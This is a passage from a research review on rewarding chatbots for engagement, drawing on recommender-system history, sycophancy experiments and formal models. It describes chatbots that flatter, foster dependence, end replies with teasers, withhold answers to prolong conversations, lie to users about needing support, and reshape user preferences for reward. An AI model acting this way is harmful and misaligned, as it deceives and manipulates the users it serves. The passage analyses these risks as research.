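The method makes the order of events especially hard to infer. The researchers predicted the logarithm of the number of messages remaining, while controlling for each message's relative position in the conversation. If relative position means the fraction of the conversation already over, then at any fixed position the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. For example, at the halfway point, a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left and a 200-message conversation has 100. Under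 that reading, the result would mean that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, which would be true even if they appeared only after a conversation was already long.

Another of their results suggests that users often expressed romantic interest first. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages. A model that matches the user's tone could produce that pattern without any reward for long conversations.

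Most of the chats for which the researchers could identify the model were with GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophancy episode. GPT-4o was also ChatGPT's default for much of the period, so it would probably dominate such a collection even if it were no more harmful than other models. Since everyone in the sample had come to harm, we can't tell from the logs how often romantic or flattering messages do no damage. The logs are mainly useful as a record of what can go wrong in conversations that would be rated very successful by turn count.

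### Telling a model to keep someone talking

Researchers can also give a model an engagement goal directly. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests manipulation by having one language model advise another that plays a vulnerable user. A third model scores each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. In one experiment, the researchers told the adviser to prioritise an outcome such as steering the user towards an option, sustaining the dialogue or increasing the user's dependence.

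These instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score for fostering dependence by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When Yue and colleagues instead told it to respect the user's autonomy, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction made much difference to GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user's resistance. A goal can therefore change how manipulative a model is, but the size of the change depends heavily on the model.

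The experiment is weaker evidence about engagement than it might seem. The published averages combine several goals, one of which is close to an instruction to foster dependence, so they don't isolate the effect of sustaining the dialogue. Every conversation also lasted exactly four turns, so no tactic could prolong one. Following an instruction also differs from learning through reward, and a model that refuses an instruction to manipulate might still drift towards manipulation if training rewarded small steps in that direction. The drop under the benign instruction may be the more useful finding, because it shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 already had some of these habits before anyone asked it to keep a user talking, and training could amplify them.

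### Does flattery bring people back?

If people return to a chatbot because it flatters them, rewarding it for return visits would teach it to flatter. Some experiments support that premise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested whether affirming replies raise trust and the intention to use a model again, and reported a clear preference for unconditional validation.

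Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order. The sycophantic chatbot was the one 54.6 percent of participants most wanted to continue with, compared with 33 percent expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one valued its objective advice.

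The same team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The study couldn't measure whether people would choose to return, because it required them to talk to their chatbot every other day.

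In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and let some of them consult a chatbot. Participants found a version prompted to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also less willing to use it again when their answer had real consequences, though the evidence for that is weaker (p < 0.10).

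These results may be compatible, because the comparisons differ. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality. Conlon and Schwardmann compared heavy flattery with the level in an ordinary chatbot, which already gave 63 percent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. They suggest that existing models may be close to the amount of validation people like best. People may also want more reassurance about a relationship than about an investment. If people do prefer a certain amount of validation, rewarding a model when users return would make a blunt model more flattering and a very flattering one less so.

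None of these studies varied flattery and then counted who came back voluntarily. OpenAI's live test of HH came closer because it measured daily return, but the candidates differed in more than tone, so something other than flattery may have brought people back. The test also did not show how strongly some people would dislike the new version. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been the ones returning more often.

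## What happened when recommender systems optimised engagement?

Companies tuned search engines, video sites and social feeds on engagement metrics long before they had chatbots, and they have tested the results on far more people. These metrics count actions such as clicking, watching or commenting, but don't measure whether the content was true or useful. A reward for getting a user to reply works the same way. In several well-documented cases, the metric went up while the product got worse, and the company had to look for a better metric. But ranking by engagement also keeps people coming back, sometimes for years, so it probably captures something they want.

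### Bad results, more searches

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, very poor results during an experiment. Those users made over 10 percent more distinct queries each and brought in over 30 percent more revenue. They had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked relatively good next to the bad results. Bing's long-term goals included its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement on both measures.

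Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of distinct queries in a month into three factors:

users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. If people average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, they make 20 queries a month. If worse results push them to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If they then start using another search engine and drop to 8 sessions, the total falls to 17.6. A short experiment would probably show only the rise in queries.

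The experimenters decide how many users get each version, so the number of users can't help them choose between versions. Queries per session should usually fall when results improve, because people find their answer sooner. The remaining factor, sessions per user, became a key part of how Bing judged its experiments, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often.

Fewer queries per session can also mean that people gave up, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing that number only if users still complete their task. Clicks are ambiguous too. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast at the top of the results page and leave without clicking, and the log will look much like that of someone who found nothing useful. A search engine rewarded for clicks could raise its score by removing the forecast. Similarly, a user who stops replying to a chatbot may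 have found what they needed or given up.

Even a plain count can change for reasons that have nothing to do with users. In another Bing experiment, developers added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a result. The code slowed the site slightly, but recorded clicks rose, probably because the delay gave browsers time to report clicks that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

### From clicks to watch time to surveys

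YouTube used to recommend videos that attracted clicks, even if people abandoned them straight away. When it announced a change, YouTube joked about the "cleavage thumbnails" that the old system had rewarded. YouTube later wrote that it learned in 2011 that a click doesn't mean someone watched the video, and that it added watch time to its signals in 2012. Clicks fell at first, but retention improved in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

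A misleading thumbnail brings little watch time, but a video can still get a lot by making people wait. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube's Beaupré gives the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. YouTube therefore also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have rated them. YouTube calls time spent on videos that people consider valuable "valued watchtime".

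Falsehoods can still satisfy viewers. Goodrow (2021), in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, writes that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them. For content like this, YouTube uses outside evaluators and models trained on their judgements. It says that changes to its recommendations in 2019 led to a 70 percent drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube used watch time to address misleading thumbnails and surveys to address disappointing videos, but it needed someone to judge the content to address false ones.

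### Fifteen points for a comment

Facebook's best-known change was based on the reasonable idea that a comment means more than a like. From 2017, its ranking counted an emoji reaction as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. In 2018, the company reorganised its News Feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, gives the weights as 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a comment, apparently depending on the comment's length.

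KEYT reports that Facebook surveyed over 69,000 users in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who they were interacting with than whether the interaction was a comment or a share. But a close friend's comment adds to the count whether it is congratulations or an insult.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that platforms typically predict how likely a person is to take each action on a post, multiply each probability by a weight, and add up the results. Suppose 10 percent of people would like a holiday photo and 1 percent would comment on it. With 1 point for a like and 15 for a comment, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. A political post that 4 percent would like and 3 percent would argue about in the comments scores 0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49, so it goes above the photo.

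The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that a BuzzFeed post about things that white people say received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. At the leaked weights, those shares and comments would be worth at least 305,000 points before any other adjustment, while an average post scored a few hundred. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his company's videos, self-care articles and animal stories had trouble competing.

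Interactions increased after the change, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, but Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns. Some Facebook staff had expected problems, including one quoted in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, who warned that the extra weight on reactions could favour controversial posts and let in more clickbait.

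These accounts rely mostly on leaked documents, and a rise in angry posts after 2018 could have had other causes. Facebook defended the change on those grounds, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Its own controlled tests, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, found little effect on the average user. The number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating was 0.5 percent higher under the new ranking, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. The damage seems to have been concentrated in political and other public content, so it would barely affect an average over all users.

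Facebook later reduced the weights. By September 2020, a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points. The blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes that the company eventually set the angry reaction's weight to zero and that engagement didn't change. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on how likely people were to comment on or share them. It kept ranking most other content by engagement.

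### Comparing one feed with another

Outside researchers have since run more careful comparisons. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each feed. They then answered questions about every tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how much higher each answer was for the engagement feed, in standard deviations.

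| Answer | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The author was angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| The tweet made me angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| I want to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement feed's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 for each). People slightly preferred its tweets overall, but the ranking served them poorly on politics, which the overall average doesn't show.

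Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the roughly 20 tweets each person rated by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. The ranking had few tweets to choose from, and half of them had already been selected for engagement, so a full feed built this way might turn out quite differently.

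An audit of X (formerly Twitter) suggests that replies are a particularly poor guide to what people want. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared 715 Americans' stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15). People's values correlated with those in posts they liked (0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans), but hardly at all with those in posts they replied to (−0.07 and 0.06).

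Only 6.8 percent of the recorded actions were replies, but X's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At the maximum weight, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight if every other action counted as much as a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with, and the system then shows them more such posts. But they recorded only 961 actions by 149 people, or about 65 replies, so the difference between replies and likes needs to be tested in a larger sample.

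These audits don't show whether hostile content causes people to use a site more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by hiding such content from some users. A browser extension first recorded two weeks of ordinary use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube by 742 participants. For the next six weeks, it hid text from a randomly chosen group of them if a classifier expected more than three in ten readers to call the text toxic. This removed 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies that the group would have seen.

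When the extension hid toxic posts, people spent 9.2 percent less time on Facebook, or 1.3 fewer minutes a day, and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there and 6 percent fewer on Twitter. A combined index of engagement on the three sites fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites where the extension hid nothing, so a platform that removed toxic posts might lose some of its users' time to a competitor that didn't. The posts and comments people wrote themselves became 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter.

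In a second experiment, 4,120 people read a few posts in a survey, and those who saw more toxic ones were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. This makes it less likely that removing 7 percent of a feed reduced its use entirely for reasons unrelated to what the removed posts contained. Readers seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts, but not to read further posts with swearing, which they found more entertaining. A platform can therefore gain engagement from posts that people dislike or from posts that they enjoy, and the number of clicks doesn't distinguish between them.

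### Experiments from the 2024 election

Two large experiments tested new feed rankings around the 2024 American presidential election. In one, William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply the ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) summarises the results. The engagement feed showed people roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. People given the engagement feed didn't post, like or share significantly more, although its ranking was meant to increase those behaviours. After the election, users found the third feed, which limited the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts, more enjoyable than the engagement feed.

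Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. A control group kept the normal ranking, while the others got one of five alternatives that used language models to find posts to promote or add, such as posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the phrase "without Sacrificing Engagement" in the paper's subtitle is true only of X. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. These declines were small, given that nobody had tuned the alternatives to keep people on the site.

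### Where engagement data does well

Engagement ranking has generally done better than little or no ranking. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that long-run retention is consistently and substantially higher with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. In experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. It also increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The normal feeds' better results aren't entirely due to engagement, because their rankings also include measures of quality.

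Participants in the 2023 workshop thought that actions requiring more effort or intent, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, were usually the most valuable for retention. Who reacts can matter too. Facebook found that comments that appealed to people with different politics tended to be much better than those that appealed to only one side. That measure is still structural, but it requires many people to react to the same text, and a private conversation with a chatbot has only one user.

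The alternatives to engagement data also have problems. Most people never answer a survey, and those who do may differ from the rest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people rarely give anything below 4 out of 5 on some questions, and they answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" One platform's predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. Return visits avoid these problems, but *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) notes that they provide much sparser data than clicks and saves. A company that wants to judge every item for every user has little besides engagement data to use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendations as "far from pervasive".

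Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well a short video matched their interests. Meta then compared the answers with its existing rules for inferring interest. When those rules indicated a match, viewers agreed 48.3 percent of the time. Meta doesn't say how often videos matched overall, but its other accuracy figures imply about 39 percent. The rules were therefore only a little better at finding matches than picking videos at random, and always predicting "no match" would have been right slightly more often than the rules were.

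A small model trained on the survey answers raised the figure from 48.3 percent to 63.2 percent. Its inputs included the main system's predictions of engagement, so those predictions still contained a good deal of information about people's interests once Meta had survey answers to interpret them. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent.

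Platforms can also design surveys to target retention directly. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and weighted them to correct for non-response. The answers predicted whether people returned the next day better than engagement signals or answers about whether a video was worth their time. This is useful to a platform, but choosing a survey question because it predicts return visits is still a way of optimising usage.

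### Short tests and long ones

Facebook and YouTube have both changed their rankings and seen the effect on engagement reverse over time. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month, these people saw about 0.4 percent more posts than everyone else and were more active by most other measures. After two years, they were less active. YouTube made roughly the opposite change, demoting videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

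Cunningham and colleagues conclude that giving some weight to quality often increases long-term retention. They report that companies usually decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks of testing. In both of these cases, a test that short would have favoured the worse content. But only a few such reversals are public, and the platforms chose what to measure as quality. Short-term gains don't always reverse, since engagement ranking has kept its advantage over chronological feeds for years.

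### Predictions for a chatbot

The same incentives are probably more powerful in conversation, because a chatbot can write whatever earns the most reward, while a recommender system can only choose among things that people have already made. A KL penalty and other rewards can limit the effect of these incentives. The record of recommender systems suggests four predictions for a policy trained on user-side signals.

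If a model is rewarded for getting another message, it would probably learn to end its replies with teasers. The user has to reply to find out whether the rest is any good, and that reply already earns the reward, just as a click on a YouTube thumbnail counted before the video had played. Many of the extra messages would probably be short, such as "yes" or "go on". Rewarding what happens several turns later would probably make teasers less common, though a model could still keep users waiting that long for what it promised.

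Rewarding a chatbot for total turns or time should lead it to withhold answers. Bing's users searched more because their first results were poor, and a chatbot could get more questions by leaving out a step that the user is sure to need. A developer could check for this with a fixed set of tasks. If the chatbot were withholding answers, people would need more turns to finish the tasks, and the share they finished would stay the same or fall. Rewarding return visits should reduce the problem for tasks like fixing a printer, where people notice that they aren't making progress and can easily look for help elsewhere.

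A chatbot rewarded for engagement would probably become more provocative mainly on subjects that people already argue about. On Twitter, people liked the engagement feed slightly more overall but liked its political tweets less. A chatbot's average rating could also improve while its political conversations got worse, and the developer would have to rate those conversations separately to notice. It is less clear which kind of user reply causes the problem when it is rewarded. Facebook gave extra weight to long comments and got more divisive content, but BlenderBot's messages became more controversial when researchers selected them for getting any reply, and not when they selected them for getting long replies.

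Finally, if a chatbot gains engagement by giving worse answers, the gain should shrink and may reverse over several months. This is the least certain prediction, because it depends on people noticing the decline and having a better alternative. Someone who uses a chatbot for company may have no obvious alternative, and someone who can't tell when an answer is wrong has no reason to leave. The prediction would also be hard to test. The changes at Facebook and YouTube were around half a percent, so a company would need a very large group of users to detect a similar change. It would also have to keep them on the same version for months, and chatbot developers often replace a model sooner than that.

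## What do formal models of engagement predict for a conversational agent?

Predictions drawn from recommender systems rest on a few well-documented cases in which engagement rose while users were left worse off. Formal models can explain why this happened and under what assumptions it should also happen in a conversation. Most of these models describe feeds of posts or videos and need some adapting, but the basic difficulty is easy to see in a single conversation.

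### Three agents, one task

Suppose each turn costs the user 1 in time and effort, and three agents get the same task. All the numbers are invented.

| Agent | What it does | Expected turns | Value to the user | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solves the task | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| B | Withholds part of the answer each time | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | Ends the conversation with nothing solved | 1 | 0 | −1 |

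After each of B's turns, the user continues with probability 0.8, which gives 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 expected turns. Rewarding length selects B, and penalizing it selects C. No size of reward or penalty selects A, because A has neither the most expected turns nor the fewest.

A reward that peaked at two turns would pick A. But it would give the same reward to an agent that spent two turns on small talk, and it would be wrong for a task that needs six turns. Rewarding return visits would probably rule out C, since using it leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It might not rule out B unless people can also try A, because B still leaves them slightly better off.

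Developers sometimes measure success by length alone. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a live test of a shopping assistant that asked customers more about what they wanted before suggesting products. The stated goal was to increase the number of rounds per session, and the new assistant had longer conversations. The extra questions may well have led to better suggestions, but the number of rounds would have risen even if the suggestions had been no better.

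### Users who carry on against their own judgement

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, like someone who keeps eating potato chips while wishing the host would take the bowl away. The considered side decides whether to open the app, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. But whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

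Four quantities determine what happens:

- **v**, the average value of an item while the considered side still wants more
- **W**, what the user could have got from the same time elsewhere
- **q**, or span, the chance after each item that the considered side still wants another
- **p**, or moreishness, the chance that an item makes the impulsive side carry on

A session has two phases. The user first gets something out of each item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once the considered side has had enough, the impulsive side may continue for another p/(1 − p) items, which cost time and bring nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

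expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Both a larger q and a larger p make sessions longer. If v is greater than W, a larger q makes the user better off, while a larger p always makes the user worse off. Agents A and B fit these formulas exactly if W is 1 and each item is a turn. Two more invented agents show how much a turn count can hide:

| Agent | v | q | p | Expected turns | Net benefit |
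|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| A with a hook at the end of each reply | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 5 |
| A good tutor | 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The last three agents all average five turns, but the user gains 1, 5 or 20.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content and the most beneficial content differ, the engaging content must either be more moreish or combine a longer span with a lower value. The hook is an example of the first case and B of the second, which they compare to a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. B's users keep going because the answer is still incomplete, not because their self-control lapses, so helping them resist their impulses wouldn't fix the problem.

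The model also predicts sudden collapses in use. If a developer strengthens the hook on agent A and changes nothing else, conversations get longer until p reaches about 0.89, where they average ten turns and the user's net benefit is zero. Any further increase makes a far-sighted user stop opening the app. A developer who tracked only conversation length would see steady improvement until users quit.

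Under fairly natural conditions, longer use is a good sign that users are benefiting. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose v is always within 0.1 of 5, p never exceeds 0.05, and the best option for users averages five turns, like the tutor. By their formula, maximising session length instead would leave users worse off by at most about 1.3 out of roughly 20. A tutor whose explanations are all about equally good might satisfy these conditions. A general-purpose assistant probably won't, because a complete answer and half an answer differ so much in value per turn.

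Surveys can help distinguish some of these situations. In the model, users' benefit eventually falls as sessions get longer if moreishness exceeds span, and eventually rises if span exceeds moreishness. A survey of people who used the hooked version of A could therefore reveal the problem. A survey of B's users would be misleading. Each turn with B gives users a net benefit of 0.2, so those who stayed for ten turns gained 2 and those who stayed for two gained 0.4. The developer would find that users benefited more from longer conversations and might decide to reward length, even though each of those users would have been better off on average with A.

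The model's assumptions fit a feed better than a conversation. The model treats items as independent draws from the same pool, but parts of a conversation can depend on each other, as when the second step of a repair is useless without the first. It also doesn't account for failed attempts. The lower ratings of longer conversations in Gooding and Grefenstette's data probably reflect repeated misunderstandings, but in this model they could only come from low value or from people getting hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users know roughly how much a visit will benefit them, and that using the platform doesn't change them.

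### Producers who choose between quality and tricks

So far we have treated the platform's content as fixed, but in reality people make posts and videos with the ranking in mind. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how they do this. Two or more creators each decide how much quality and how many tricks, such as clickbait headlines, to put into one piece of content. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks, and ignore anything that would leave them worse off than not using the platform. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would accept.

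It might seem that creators would specialise, with some making good content and others making clickbait. Under these assumptions they don't. If all users are alike and tricks cost something, the content with more tricks has at least as much quality. The reason is that quality lets a creator get away with tricks. In one version of the model, a user's benefit is

quality − tricks/t + α

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the benefit of content made with no effort. If both are 1, a creator who uses 3 units of tricks needs 2 units of quality to keep the user from leaving. More quality than that would be a wasteful way to gain engagement, because tricks are cheaper.

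Competition between creators then removes most of what users might have gained. When users are alike and α is positive, engagement ranking leaves them worse off than random recommendations would. Random recommendations give creators no reason to make an effort, so users get plain content worth α. With engagement ranking and tricks that take no effort, creators add tricks until users gain nothing. This result depends on users being alike. With two kinds of user, Immorlica and colleagues found cases where engagement ranking did better than random recommendations and others where it did worse.

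Their empirical evidence is thin. In survey data from 1,730 people about the tweets in their feeds, tweets with angrier authors tended to have more likes, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement feed and close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. They used likes as the measure of quality, which is awkward because a like is also a form of engagement.

A chatbot has no rival creators, because one policy writes every message. Immorlica and colleagues don't analyse this case, but their formula suggests that quality and tricks would still rise together, this time as the model becomes more capable. Suppose engagement is quality plus tricks, t and α are again 1, and the policy can reach a quality of at most 2. It earns the most engagement by using 3 units of tricks, which leaves the user with no net benefit. If a better model raises the maximum quality to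 4, the policy can use 5 units of tricks, and the user still gains nothing.

Competition between products could limit tricks in a way that competition between creators doesn't. If another chatbot offers the user a benefit of 2, the policy with a quality of 4 can use at most 3 units of tricks without losing the user. The level of tricks therefore depends heavily on how good the alternatives are and how easily the user can switch to them.

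When a platform has many creators and its users differ widely in their tolerance, each creator can realistically compete for only one group of users, so quality isn't worth much investment. With N sufficiently different groups, average quality under engagement ranking can be as low as 1/N, compared with two-thirds if the platform ranked by quality. A chatbot is the only author and can serve every group with the same underlying abilities, so this reason for poor quality mostly disappears. Lost trust also affects a single author differently. A creator whose misleading headline puts people off a site harms all the other creators too, but a chatbot that disappoints people loses its own future conversations. That should discourage tricks, provided the reward covers a long enough period to include the loss.

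One result of the model probably doesn't apply to chatbots. When tricks take creators more effort, the average quality that users get can fall, because creators then put more of their effort into tricks. A trained policy has no such effort budget unless the developer limits its response length or computation, so the result is a poor argument against penalising a chatbot's tricks.

The model's weakest assumption for task-oriented chatbots is that quality always increases engagement. When agent A solves a task in two turns, quality shortens the conversation. Rewarding turns would then favor a policy that provides only enough quality to keep people from leaving, which is roughly what B does. The model suits companionship or entertainment better. It also assumes that users can judge the content before they accept it, so it cannot account for errors that users find convincing.

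### Agents that change what the user wants

Both models assume that the user's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It adds the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the Markov decision process. In that process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. The person's cognitive state determines how they judge each action, and the system's actions can change that state.

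Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he gives it a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives each one +100. Over two steps, the rewards sum to zero. Over three or more, the policy with the highest total reward always shows Bob conspiracy theories. They point out that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning count rewards this way, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that time. A structural reward for replies or return visits would also depend on the user's preferences at the time.

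A more general proof covers cases where a user has two possible sets of preferences and can change irreversibly from one to the other. If the changed user gives a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the user. This holds whether the change is good or bad for the user.

Researchers had already disagreed about whether planning ahead was the problem. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Krueger and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping systems short-sighted so that they would gain nothing from influencing people. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a system planning one step ahead can have an incentive to do it, while work at YouTube had suggested that planning further ahead could remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues argue that all of these views can be right about different kinds of influence:

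| Kind of influence | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Takes many steps to carry out | The system can't learn it | The system can learn it |
| Costs reward now and pays later | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Pays now and costs reward later, like clickbait | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

No single horizon is therefore safe for a chatbot. Rewarding only the next reply favours teasers, while rewarding months of return visits could favour making people dependent, which takes longer and brings its reward later. A policy trained on separate ten-turn conversations could hardly learn a strategy that takes months, though it might learn a quick habit that happens to have the same effect.

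It is also unclear what the system should aim for instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Serving the user's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. For example, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user would otherwise have come to question. Serving the user's final preferences rewards the system for making the user easy to please. Comparing the user with how they would have developed without the system, an approach from 2022 work by Carroll and by Farquhar, would not lead the system to help people improve beyond that. The most cautious objective allows only influence that every possible version of the user prefers to no action, which often leaves the system with nothing it may do. The formalism also doesn't show which influence is legitimate, because the same numbers can describe a conspiracy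 theorist or someone who has learned to like something worthwhile.

These examples are deliberately small. They prove that an objective can fail, not that it usually does, and they assume that each action's effect on a person is known. There is weak evidence that heavy use has lasting effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who initially used companion chatbots more intensively tended to keep doing so, and that this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. The initial level of use had no significant direct association with later well-being, and other differences between people could explain the pattern.

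An agent may be able to keep people engaged by changing what they believe about themselves, without changing their tastes. In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) model an emotional support chatbot that earns a reward only when the user continues. The chatbot knows whether the user needs support, but the user doesn't. Suppose 20 percent of users need it, and people continue if they think the chance that they need it is at least 50 percent. The chatbot does best by telling everyone who needs support, and a quarter of those who don't, that they need it. Then 40 percent of users continue, half of whom don't need support. If the chatbot lied more often, people would stop believing it.

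Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception doesn't make users worse off, which is true only compared with having no useful information. In this example, users make the right choice 80 percent of the time whether they follow the lying chatbot's advice or ignore it and never continue. With an honest chatbot, they would always make the right choice, so the lying removes the whole benefit they could have gained from the chatbot's knowledge.

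Users' self-knowledge limits how often the chatbot can lie. If users' sense of their own state is also right 80 percent of the time, and the chatbot has to convince even those who feel fine, it can lie to only about 6 percent of the people who don't need support. Users in this model also know how often the chatbot lies and allow for it, which real users could hardly do. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) instead begins with a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Over repeated rounds, a chatbot that selects its evidence to please such a user can make them almost certain of something false.

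### Does the comparison with feeds hold?

The most obvious difference between a conversational agent and a recommender system is that the agent can write messages to order. Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, show why that could matter a great deal. Their user is fully rational, has no impulses and can leave at any time. In their example, the user must choose between two options that seem equally likely to be right. The right choice is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and each unit of time spent waiting for information subtracts 2.

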